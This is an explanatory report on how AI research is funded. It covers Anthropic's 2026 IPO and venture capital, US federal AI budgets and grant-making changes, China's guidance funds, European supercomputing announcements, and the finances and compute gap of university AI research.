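Venture investors make their money when they sell, and Anthropic's listing on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 gave them a public price for one of their most valuable holdings. Anthropic (2026) and some existing shareholders offered 980 million shares at $83 each, worth about $81 billion. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) describes the listing as the largest ever, ahead of SpaceX's earlier in the year.

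The offering mainly raised money for Anthropic. Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million shares, worth about $2 billion, and the company received the other $91.6 billion. With the suppliers' $26.0 billion, Anthropic took in $117.6 billion before fees, nearly as much as the cash it had when it filed to go public.

Most earlier investors have to wait before they can sell. Lee reports that the first restrictions end on 15 December, when holders may sell up to 303 million shares. Until then only about 8.6% of Anthropic's shares can trade, so a modest change in demand can change the price substantially.

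Anthropic's share price has already moved a long way. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They closed at $88.30 the next day (MarketWatch, 2026, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*) and at $82.79 on 25 November, just below the offer price. By 2 December they were back at $111.78. A venture fund that held the shares throughout would have recorded a 15% loss and then a 35% gain in under two weeks, usually without being able to sell any.

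Some of the risk has now passed to ordinary savers. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its public offering for individual investors, and pension funds that would never join a private round can buy the shares on the exchange.

The listing won't solve the wider shortage of exits. NVCA counted 859 American unicorns in 2025, and few of them are preparing to go public. Stanford and colleagues expect listings by SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI to be worth more together than all American venture-backed exits since 2000. They also expect many venture funds and their investors to receive nothing from these listings.

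Going public can also change a company's research. In a 2015 study, the economist Shai Bernstein compared American technology firms that went public with firms that planned to but withdrew, often after a fall in the stock market. The quality of the public firms' own inventions declined, measured by how often later patents cited them, and many of their best inventors left. These firms also bought more inventions from outside. Anthropic may turn out differently, because it needs new models to keep its revenue and its founders hold 50.1% of the votes, according to Lee.

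### Does venture capital produce more innovation?

The best-known estimate of venture capital's effect on innovation comes from a 2000 study by the economists Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner. They compared patents, corporate R&D and venture capital in twenty American manufacturing industries over about three decades. Between 1983 and 1992, venture capital averaged less than 3% of corporate R&D spending, but they estimated that it may have accounted for 8% of industrial innovation. A dollar of venture capital was associated with roughly three times as many patents as a dollar of corporate R&D.

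Investors might have chosen industries that were about to produce more inventions anyway. To address this, Kortum and Lerner used a 1979 policy change, in which the US Department of Labor clarified that pension funds could invest in venture capital. Fundraising then rose for reasons unrelated to new inventions, and they still found that venture capital increased patenting. But the policy reached every industry at the same time, so the test relies on some industries having attracted more venture capital than others beforehand, and those industries may have had better prospects for other reasons.

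Patents are also an imperfect measure. A start-up may patent an idea that a large firm would keep secret, because it needs something to show investors. Kortum and Lerner checked this with 530 firms in one Massachusetts county and found that later patents cited venture-backed firms' patents more often, which suggests that the inventions weren't trivial. It is harder to correct for research that somebody else paid for. A start-up built on a university discovery gets the patents, while the cost of the discovery appears in a government budget.

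The estimate is a poor guide to AI. Venture capital was tiny beside corporate R&D in the industries that Kortum and Lerner studied. In 2025, by contrast, NVCA counted $222 billion of American AI deals, between 1.6 and 3.5 times the estimated cost of all AI research by American companies. The study gives no reason to think that an extra dollar still buys three times as many inventions at that scale. Frontier labs also keep many of their methods secret, so patent counts would leave out much of what they discover.

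Later work gives stronger evidence that venture investors contribute more than money. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend (2016) studied new airline routes that shortened investors' trips to companies they had already backed. Those companies went on to produce more important patents, although the number of patents rose by only about 3%. They were also more likely to go public or be acquired. The routes had little to do with the quality of any one company, so the investors' involvement probably caused the improvement.

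In 2020, Lerner and Ramana Nanda argued that venture capital suits only a narrow range of technologies, although it has backed many of the world's most influential companies. A good candidate needs little money at first, can be tested quickly, and can then grow very fast. Software usually meets those conditions, but new materials and energy technologies often don't, because they need expensive plants and years of testing before anyone knows whether they will sell.

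Lerner and Nanda also worry that a small number of firms decide which radical technologies get money. They found that about 50 venture firms raised half of all the capital in the years before their study. In the first quarter of 2026, five firms raised 73.1% of new American commitments. Funds with at least $500 million hold 58.7% of the money still waiting to be invested, up from 39.9% a decade earlier, according to PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025). Lerner and Nanda are also concerned that investors have become less strict about how founders run their companies, as competition for popular start-ups has given founders more bargaining power.

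AI software companies fit Lerner and Nanda's description well because they can rent an existing model, build a product in weeks and find out almost immediately whether customers want it. Frontier labs fit it only partly, because they can test ideas on small models but have to spend billions of dollars before they know how good a full-size model will be. This helps explain why they turned to suppliers and sovereign funds for funding.

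Investors sometimes pay for slow research when the possible reward is large enough. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, began with a plan to release no product until it had built a safe AI system more capable than people. It raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as much as Databricks, a data company with thousands of customers. A reputation like Sutskever's is rare, and few other research groups could raise even a hundredth of that sum on similar terms.

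## Government grants, contracts and state investment funds

Governments can pay for research that may never make money and wait much longer for results than a venture fund can. But the sums they announce often differ widely from what they spend. For fiscal 2026, the US president requested $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the largest federal funder of computing research at universities. Congress provided $8.75 billion, and more than $1 billion of that was uncommitted when the year ended.

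### How states pay

| Method | Who chooses | Usual time | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed grant | Agency staff, on the advice of outside scientists | Six months to a year | Published results and trained researchers |
| DARPA-style programme | One manager, within a budget the director approves | A few months to choose teams, three to five years to finish | Prototypes, and the option to stop early |
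| Purchase | Officials, usually after competing bids | Weeks to years | A product or service, and sometimes new research |
| Shares | Fund managers, within official guidelines | Months to invest, a decade or more to sell | Part-ownership and some influence |
| Public computing | Officials choose the machine, and panels share out its time | Years to build, weeks or months to get access | Computing for researchers who can't afford their own |

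A researcher who wants an NSF grant submits a proposal, and several outside experts judge it. A programme officer weighs their advice and recommends which proposals to fund. The NSF funds about 18% of the proposals it receives, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a congressional hearing. Nobody directs the work afterwards. The university usually owns any patents, and the government can use the inventions for free.

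Expert reviewers have some ability to predict which projects will succeed. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Among funded projects, those with a score one standard deviation worse received 15% fewer citations. But reviewers also tend to be cautious. In a 2016 experiment by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, experts gave lower scores to more novel medical proposals. Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, considers the National Science Foundation well run but criticises it for favouring conservative research and making scientists compete too hard for money. Faherty adds that without a widely accepted measure of scientific quality, it is hard to tell whether another system would do better.

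### The DARPA model

DARPA, the defence agency that supported much early AI research, gives individuals far more power. It employs about 100 programme managers, mostly scientists and engineers who stay for three to five years. Each manager proposes a goal and, once the director approves a budget, picks teams from universities and companies, sets milestones, and can move money from a failing team to a promising one.

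A recent example is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build software that finds and repairs security flaws without human help. DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes, and AI companies provided free use of their models. In the August 2025 final, the seven finalists' systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43. The teams then released their software for anyone to use, which would have given venture investors little reason to fund it.

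Managers can also fund proposals that divide reviewers. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney (2018) studied ARPA-E, the energy department's version of DARPA, and found that its managers preferred proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer rated them highly. ARPA-E would have rejected some of those proposals if it had selected them by average score.

The approach depends on a clear goal and a good manager. It suits a question like "can software repair this flaw?" better than "why do neural networks learn?", which has no obvious milestone. Britain adopted the model in 2023 with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which began with £800 million. One of its programmes has £59 million to develop mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely, which few companies were funding.

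### The state as customer

Governments buy AI systems to use them, and any research is a by-product. Stanford HAI counts $3.9 billion in federal AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, plus $650 million in "other transaction agreements", which let agencies avoid many of the usual purchasing rules. The median agreement was worth almost $1 million, compared with about $150,000 for contracts and $304,000 for grants. The defence department accounted for 74% of the money in contracts and agreements in 2024.

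The announced value of a government contract is often the maximum that can be spent. In July 2025 the US defence department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department could spend much less than the $800 million total, and much of the spending would pay for adapting existing models to military work.

A purchase can still lead to new products if the supplier learns from it. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023) studied Chinese facial-recognition firms that won police contracts. Firms whose contracts gave them access to more surveillance video later produced more commercial software than firms that received less. The state had in effect given those firms research data that money alone could not buy, and this reduced the privacy of the people in the videos.

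### Shares and shared computers

A government that buys shares may get its money back, unlike one that gives a grant. In August 2025 the United States bought about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised as grants. China buys shares on a much larger scale through its state guidance funds.

Governments also buy computers and share them among researchers. The main American example is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and non-profit organisations. Researchers apply for computing time, data or access to models. Companies provide much of the computing. Microsoft, for example, promised $20 million in cloud credits, and Nvidia promised $30 million of computing and software. These gifts make a small public budget go further, but young researchers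 end up training on the donors' products, and donors can stop giving.

In 2023, a federal task force had recommended a much larger version of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), costing $2.6 billion over six years. Even that would have been only about $430 million a year, or 5% of what OpenAI spent on computing for R&D in 2025. NAIRR can support experiments on small models and studies of existing ones, but it can't give universities enough computing to train models like OpenAI's.

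### American AI budgets by agency

The table adds funding for AI programmes to funding for AI work that agencies report under other computing programmes. It uses figures from the National Science and Technology Council, in millions of dollars.

| Agency | 2024, actual | 2025, estimate | 2026, request | Change, 2025 to request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 | −41% |
| NSF | 825 | 890 | 517 | −42% |
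| Energy department, including nuclear weapons agency | 468 | 646 | 531 | −18% |
| Defence department, except DARPA | 483 | 531 | 394 | −26% |
| DARPA | 322 | 324 | 242 | −25% |
| All others | 543 | 536 | 391 | −27% |
| Total | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 | −33% |

NIH ranks first only because agencies' totals include programmes that are mainly about other subjects. Such programmes, chiefly for analysing large medical datasets, make up more than three-quarters of NIH's 2025 figure. If only programmes mainly about AI are counted, the defence department, including DARPA, leads with $754 million, followed by the NSF with $549 million.

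The proposed cut at DARPA was partly a shift between research areas. Its AI programmes would have lost $82 million, while its electronics research, which could eventually produce better chips for AI, would have gained $270 million.

Stanford HAI arrives at a much higher total for 2024, about $5.9 billion, of which $5.05 billion was grants. It attributes 38% of the grants, or about $1.9 billion, to the NSF, more than twice what the agency reported. Stanford HAI starts counting an award once AI work appears in it, so its total probably includes whole projects in which AI plays a small part. The total also includes purchases that aren't research. Using this total would raise the public share of American AI research from 3–6% to about 4–8%.

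### What Congress did with the requests

A president's budget request has no legal force. Congress decides how much each agency receives, and the agency then commits the money to particular projects. Congress may also have "authorised" a sum years earlier, which permits spending but provides no money. A 2022 law, for example, authorised $18.9 billion for the NSF in fiscal 2027, nearly five times what the president requested.

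Congress rejected most of the cuts proposed for 2026 when it completed the budgets in January 2026. The table combines figures from the House Science Committee and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' article *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

| Agency | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $3.9bn | $8.75bn | $4.0bn |
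| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | $0.83bn | $1.85bn | $0.85bn |
| NIH | $27bn–$30bn | $47.5bn | $41bn |

The $2.8 billion requested for AI is therefore a poor guide to what agencies could spend in 2026. The National Science and Technology Council still used the request in its May 2026 report and gave no AI total for the budgets Congress had enacted. If the NSF had put the same share of its budget into AI as in 2025, it would have spent about $860 million instead of the $517 million in the request.

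An enacted budget increase can also be a poor guide to AI funding. The budget of NIST, which writes technical standards and tests AI models, rose by $690 million between 2025 and 2026. The 2026 budget included $663 million for one-time projects, mostly buildings and local programmes that members of Congress had picked, and $56 million for AI work.

The 2027 budget request repeats most of the cuts but protects AI more than other subjects. The NSF would lose 55% of its budget and expects it could then fund only 7% of proposals. It would still spend $655 million on AI, about a sixth of its remaining budget. NIST's AI budget would rise to $73 million, mainly to expand a centre that evaluates frontier models for security risks, according to the House Science Committee.

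Congress again seems unlikely to agree to cuts on that scale. House appropriators supported cutting the NSF's budget by 20%, to about $7 billion, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $8.8 billion for the NSF and $1.1 billion for NIST. A temporary law keeps the agencies running until 11 December 2026. As the Stand Up for Science Foundation stresses in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the two chambers had in early December not yet settled the amounts or the conditions on how agencies must spend them. The foundation, which campaigns for research funding, wants conditions strict enough to stop the administration from delaying or redirecting the money.

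### Money that agencies did not hand out

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) committed $6.4 billion of research funds in 2026, 23% less than the year before, according to *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics. The agency made 6,218 awards, compared with 8,647 in 2025 and 10,937 in 2024. Estimates of the amount it held back range from $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion.

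The unspent money may not be lost, because the NSF has two years to spend its research budget and didn't have to return the remainder to the Treasury (Quinn, 2026, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*). An NSF spokesman said the agency had carried the funds over for priorities that match the administration's. Most of a sum of about $1 billion was reportedly for Grand Research Challenges, a White House initiative covering fields including AI and advanced materials.

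Part of the fall in awards came from a change in when the NSF pays grants. It used to pay many of them in yearly instalments. In 2026 it began paying most new grants in full at the start and also paid off older ones early, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Nature. This leaves less money for new projects in the first years even if total spending stays the same, but it doesn't explain why total commitments fell.

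AI researchers probably suffered less than most. The NSF's social science division had made only 84 new awards by August, about 11% of its usual number, and those were mainly in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making. But funding for applied technology doesn't always reach scientists doing basic AI research. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that the NSF's directorate for technology and partnerships grew by 46% between 2024 and 2026, while its six traditional research directorates, one of which covers computer science, lost 16%. All six lost more than the 5% Congress allowed. The technology directorate must also give a large part of its budget to small businesses.

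NIH spent its whole research budget of about $34 billion in 2026. Noam Ross, whose group Grant Witness tracks federal awards, told AIP that the contrast shows how much difference instructions from Congress can make. However, NIH made fewer awards in both 2025 and 2026 and took longer to make them, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). Universities often didn't learn which projects had won money until near the end of the financial year.

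### Who should choose the projects

The administration also wants to change who selects research. An executive order of August 2025 requires senior appointees to review many federal awards. In 2026 the White House budget office proposed rules that would go further and let political appointees choose which proposals receive grants. Thousands of scientists objected. In April 2026 President Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees the NSF.

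Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defended the proposal to Congress in July. He said too few grants were going to groundbreaking ideas and promised that NSF awards would still depend on merit, Kovac reports. The studies of peer review partly support his first point. But letting appointees choose differs from the DARPA model, in which managers usually know the field, work on a programme for years and have to show results. A political appointee may have no training in the subject and has more reason to favour projects that please the government.

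The temporary funding law suspends the rule change until 11 December, according to Kovac in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*. The NSF is also combining many of its funding calls into larger programmes with more specific purposes. Stone (2026), the official running the agency, writes in the letter *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* that it will keep judging proposals on merit but be more deliberate about the overall mix of work it funds. In practice, this gives staff more say over which subjects are funded, while outside reviewers still compare proposals within each subject.

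### The Genesis Mission

The largest new federal programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The energy department is to connect the government's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in one platform, on which AI systems could propose experiments and analyse the results.

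The mission started with little money of its own. An earlier law had given the energy department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI, and had given the department's nuclear weapons agency $115 million for AI in national security. The department signed agreements with 24 companies, universities and foundations in December 2025, published a list of 26 scientific problems in February 2026 and invited research proposals in March.

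The $5 billion that Kratsios announced in July is more than the federal government's entire AI R&D budget for 2025. But it will come from the existing budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies, according to Kovac, so it mostly moves money between subjects. Chemists who use AI, for example, may gain funding at the expense of those who don't.

### Defence spending outside the tables

The agency table includes $854 million of AI research at the defence department and DARPA in 2025, but leaves out much larger sums. For fiscal 2026 the department requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, 21 times its AI research request in the table, including $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. Most of the difference is for buying and developing equipment, so it belongs with purchases, although testing a new drone's software may well count as experimental development.

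The table also leaves out secret research. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, takes part in the federal computing research programme, but the National Science and Technology Council gives no figures for IARPA. Outsiders can't estimate how much AI research this omits, but even a few billion dollars would raise the public share noticeably.

### China's guidance funds

A ministry, province or city usually puts up part of the money for a Chinese guidance fund and invites state-owned companies, banks and private investors to provide the rest. The government may offer these investors a larger share of the profits to persuade them to join. Professional managers often run the fund, or divide it among several smaller funds that choose which companies to invest in.

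Local governments have usually wanted more than a financial return, and many required fund managers to invest one or two times the city's contribution in local companies. A manager investing a small inland city's money might therefore choose a weak local firm over a better one in Shenzhen. In January 2025 China's central government told local authorities to stop setting up funds to lure businesses from elsewhere and encouraged them to relax these quotas. It also told them to judge a fund on its whole portfolio, because officials who feared punishment for a single loss had avoided risky young companies.

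A state investment fund can raise far less than its announced target. Ngor Luong, Zachary Arnold and Ben Murphy, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that by early 2020 Chinese officials had set up 1,741 guidance funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan. The funds had raised 4.8 trillion yuan, or 43% of the target.

The economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2024) estimated that government funds invested $912 billion in companies between 2000 and 2023, and that a fifth of it, $184 billion, went to AI firms. They found that government funds spread their money over more of the country than private venture capital funds did, and backed AI firms that looked weaker at the time, judged by measures such as how much software they had produced. Yet those firms later grew faster than the ones private funds had chosen. Private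 investors also tended to follow government funds into a company, especially when the company had a poor record and the government investor was from its home town.

One explanation is that local officials know things about nearby firms that a distant investor can't easily learn. If so, state funds spot some good companies early. But officials can also help a firm after investing in it, with contracts, land, permits or data, and the firm would then grow faster even if they had chosen it at random. Private investors might follow because they expect that help to continue. A weak firm also has more room to grow than a strong one. The study can't fully separate these explanations, and the funds may not have earned a good return on the $184 billion even if the firms grew faster.

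Some state investments have failed badly. Hongxin, a chip maker that Wuhan officials supported, planned a factory costing nearly $20 billion but collapsed without making chips commercially. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI labs, built its early models with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund with the same founder, rather than from state funds. But Zhipu, another model developer, raised money from state funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within a few weeks in March 2025.

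That same month the central government announced a national venture fund that it hoped would attract nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) over 20 years, twice the life of a normal venture fund. That target includes other investors' money, and the central government itself was to contribute about 100 billion yuan. The fund began work in December 2025 with three regional funds of at least 50 billion yuan each. It concentrates on small, young companies in fields such as AI and quantum technology.

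Figures for guidance funds also exclude Chinese research grants, for which no complete official AI total exists. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold estimated in 2019 that the Chinese government spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI R&D in 2018. The range is wide because outsiders know little about this spending, and the estimate is now very old.

### Announcements and spending in Europe

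In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Private investors had promised €150 billion of that. The plan included €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. By June 2025, 76 groups had submitted non-binding expressions of interest in building one.

The Commission proposed that the EU cover up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, that the host countries at least match this, and that private partners supply most of the rest. Those partners would want paying customers, so much of the capacity could go to companies serving users. Most of the total is for construction, as with the capex of the large American firms.

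Europe's existing public computers give a better idea of actual spending. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, cost about €500 million to buy and run, split between the EU and German governments. It opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Stanford HAI counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from three in 2018. It counts 41 in North America and 85 in China. Each machine counts equally, regardless of size, and private companies own most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity. The European Commission says it provides about €1 billion a year in grants and other direct support for AI.

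European countries awarded about $3.7 billion of public AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, including $1.6 billion in Britain, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. The figures often record the most that an agency may spend over several years. They also exclude grants, so they shouldn't be compared directly with the American total of $20.4 billion, more than three-quarters of which is grants. The United States awarded about $4.6 billion in contracts and similar agreements, not much more than Europe.

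Adding up government announcements can overstate funding, because a project may be cancelled and then announced again. In October 2023 the British government promised a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, at a cost of £800 million. A new government shelved it in August 2024, along with £500 million for AI computing, and said its predecessor had never set the money aside. In June 2025 the new government promised up to £750 million for an Edinburgh machine. The two Edinburgh promises total up to £1.55 billion, but the computer did not yet exist.

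The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol opened in July 2025 and cost £225 million. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips and is the largest part of Britain's equivalent of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The British government aims to expand its resource twentyfold by 2030.

### Do grants help firms?

A firm that wins a grant may have been better than its rivals to begin with, so its later success is weak evidence that the grant helped. In a 2017 study of the US Department of Energy's grants to small businesses, Sabrina Howell addressed this problem by comparing firms just above the funding cut-off with those just below it. Officials had ranked the applicants in each competition, so firms close to the cut-off on either side should have been almost equally good.

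A first grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. It also increased patenting and made the firm more likely to earn revenue. On these figures, the government spent roughly $1.7 million ($150,000 ÷ 0.09) on grants for each additional firm that attracted venture capital. The effect was strongest for firms that had trouble raising money elsewhere. Howell concluded that the grants worked because firms used them to build and test prototypes, and that the prestige of winning probably mattered little. Later grants of up to $1 million did much less.

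This is good evidence that public funding can attract private investment, but it comes from young energy firms. An AI start-up that rents an existing model may not need a grant to test its product, and $150,000 would make no difference to a frontier lab. The results probably apply best to companies with expensive prototypes and few early investors, such as makers of new chips or scientific instruments.

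The critics have support from a 2000 study by Scott Wallsten, which found that grants from the wider federal small-business programme replaced firms' own R&D spending dollar for dollar. His sample consisted mostly of publicly traded companies, which had other ways to raise money, so the two studies are compatible. A government that funds established firms can easily pay for research they would have done anyway. Officials may still prefer such firms, because choosing a company with a long record is easier to defend if the project fails.

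Howell and three colleagues later studied how the US Air Force chose topics for its small-business grants. In most competitions, officials specified the technology they wanted. Winning one had no measurable effect on a firm's chances of getting venture capital, though it did make the firm more likely to win further grants of the same kind. From 2018 the Air Force also held open competitions, in which firms proposed their own ideas. Winners were more likely to attract venture capital and to sell technology to the military. Part of the difference is that the open competitions drew younger firms that had seldom worked for the government. The open competitions also let firms suggest uses that officials had not thought of.

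## Universities and philanthropy

American universities spent just under $4.0 billion on computing research in fiscal 2024, less than half of what OpenAI spent on compute for R&D in 2025. The federal government covers two-thirds of the cost of this university research, and the universities themselves cover about a fifth.

### Who pays for university computing research

The table uses NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*, which covers universities that spend at least $1 million a year on research.

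| Source of money, fiscal 2024 | Computing research | Share of computing | Share of all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | $2,597m | 66% | 55% |
| Universities' own funds | $857m | 22% | 26% |
| Companies | $188m | 5% | 5% |
| Charities and other non-profits | $110m | 3% | 6% |
| State and local government | $96m | 2% | 5% |
| Other | $108m | 3% | 3% |

The defence department is the largest federal funder of university computing research. It provided $1,151 million, ahead of the NSF with $910 million and the health department with $214 million, according to NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*. In other fields the health department is the main funder, and defence provides about a sixth of federal money.

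These figures cover all of computer and information science, including databases and networks, but leave out AI research in other departments. Electrical engineers spent another $4.4 billion, some of it on chips and machine learning. Nobody publishes a figure for university AI research alone.

Universities freely choose to spend less of their own money on research than the "institution funds" total suggests. Across all fields, about 23% of that total is overhead that outside funders didn't cover, and another 6% is money universities had to contribute to win a grant, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds*. If computing follows the same pattern, universities freely chose to spend about $600 million of the $857 million.

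The reported company share may be too low because NCSES's *Higher Education Research and Development Survey* counts a gift that passes through a university's own foundation as the university's money or as "other". A company or a rich graduate can therefore pay for a laboratory without the money being counted as company or charity funding.

Universities still devote an unusually large share of their R&D to basic research. The share was 63% in 2024, down from 67% in 2010, according to Gowder, while companies spend about 6% of their own research money on it.

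British research councils normally pay 80% of a project's full cost. Universities cover much of the gap with fees from overseas students, so a fall in student visas can reduce research. In Germany, companies paid for about 13% of university research across all fields in 2019, more than twice the American share, probably because engineering departments there work closely with manufacturers.

### One laboratory's budget

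Suppose an American professor wins a three-year, $600,000 grant, long the upper limit for the NSF's small computing projects. The university pays the professor's salary during term. The other costs below are illustrative but typical of a large research university.

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Stipends and health insurance: one doctoral student for three years, another for two | $240,000 |
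| Tuition for the same students | $110,000 |
| Half a month of the professor's summer pay each year | $30,000 |
| Travel and publication fees | $18,000 |
| Rented computing | $28,000 |
| Overhead: 55% of everything except tuition | $174,000 |
| Total | $600,000 |

Including overhead, which pays for buildings, electricity, libraries and administrators, each student costs about $96,000 a year, and the student receives less than half of that. A British research council student cost less, roughly £26,000 in 2025–26 including fees, because stipends are lower and the councils don't normally pay overhead on studentships.

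At $4 an hour for a recent Nvidia chip, $28,000 buys 7,000 hours, enough to run an eight-chip server for about five weeks over three years. Buying can be a better deal because universities usually charge no overhead on expensive equipment. The professor could spend the same share of the grant on one high-end chip and a machine to hold it, and run it for up to 26,000 hours if the university paid for the power. However, this setup couldn't run a model that needs eight chips at once.

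The overhead rate changes the result more than anything else. Many foundations allow only 10% or 15%, and federal agencies tried to impose a 15% limit in 2025 before courts blocked them. At 15%, the professor could rent about 34,500 chip-hours, five times as many. But the building and administrators would cost the same, so the university would have to find the money elsewhere or do without some of them.

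Winning a grant also takes time. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the NSF's success rate fell from 26% to 19% in fiscal 2025. At that rate, an average professor would have to write about five proposals for each award, with no funding for the work on the four that fail. The paper also describes a $293 million call for proposals under the Genesis Mission that gave applicants about six weeks, which favours universities that already have teams and grant-writing staff.

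### The compute gap

Meta used 30.8 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time to train the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, about 4,400 times the laboratory's allowance. Epoch AI estimated that xAI spent around $490 million training Grok 4 in 2025, more than half of what the NSF spent on computing research at all American universities in 2024.

DeepSeek reported a much lower cost for its V3 model. It used 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million to rent, or fewer than ten grants like the professor's. A rich university could afford that once, but the figure covers only the final training run.

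A typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics chips at a time in 2024, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, according to a survey by Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University that Allen and Taufer cite. The survey had only 50 respondents, so its percentages are rough. Through careful engineering, Khandelwal's team also worked out how to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) on four chips in 18 days. The model's original developers had used 64 chips for three days, almost three times as much chip time.

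In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The average industry model in 2021 was 29 times as large as the average academic one. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author also rose, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues studied what they called the "compute divide". They found that as training costs rose, purely academic teams became rarer in the fields that need the most computing, especially research on large general-purpose models. Academics also increasingly built on models that companies had trained and released. The timing suggests that cost was a cause, but companies were also hiring professors in these fields away from universities, and a study of trends can't easily separate the two effects.

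Industry is further ahead in newer counts. Stanford HAI reports that companies produced 87 of 95 notable models in 2025, universities produced one, and collaborations between the two produced five. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, partly for setting new performance records, which favours whoever has the most chips. Although the count is a good measure of who builds leading models, it is therefore a poor measure of who does AI research. For example, academic teams still wrote most of the papers in Houssard's sample.

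The gap between universities has grown too. In a group of 57 American computing departments, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending in the bottom quarter hardly grew, according to Allen and Taufer. Shared public machines haven't closed the gap, as the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on national academic systems between 2014 and 2023.

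### Where new PhDs go

The share of American AI PhDs taking industry jobs rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, but the rise seems to have stopped. According to Stanford HAI, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and all of the increase went into academia. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*, a blog post on the same data, gives industry's share as 62.75% in 2024, down from a peak of 77% in 2022.

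The 77% figure for 2022 conflicts with the older figure of 71%, most likely because the data or method changed. But the newer figures are consistent with each other. For every 100 new PhDs in 2022, there were 122 in 2024. Industry hired 77 of the 100 in 2022 and 62.75% of the 122 in 2024, which is also about 77. Companies were hiring about as many new PhDs as before, and universities took the rest.

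Some of those academic jobs are probably temporary research posts, and the people in them may join a company a few years later. In computing as a whole, industry's share rose only from 60.4% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2025, according to CRA, the association of North American computing departments. Industry still pays new PhDs more than universities do.

The loss of senior people may matter more, because each professor trains many students. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was strongest when the professors who left were tenured or worked on deep learning, which fits the explanation that students had learned less about AI. But professors may have left universities already in decline, and although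 Gofman and Jin tested for this, they couldn't assign departures at random.

### What companies give, and on what terms

Companies support academic AI research in several ways, on very different terms. A gift usually comes with no contract. For example, Google's programme for early-career professors gives up to $60,000, which the professor can spend on almost any research. Google gets no rights to the results, but it gets to know the professor and the students, and it can decline to give again.

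Under a research contract, a company pays for a defined project, normally including full overhead. It can often read papers a month or two before publication to remove confidential information and decide whether to patent anything, and it may have the first option to license an invention. Universities generally refuse terms that let a sponsor block a paper altogether.

Joint appointments let a researcher work for a university and a company at the same time. Yann LeCun kept his chair at New York University while leading AI research at Facebook, later Meta, from 2013 until 2025. These professors bring students problems, data and sometimes computing that a university can't offer. But they have less time to teach, and the two employers have to agree on who owns an idea that could have come from either job. Houssard found that papers by mixed teams of academic and company researchers did better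 than purely academic ones, but that their questions and working practices were closer to industry's.

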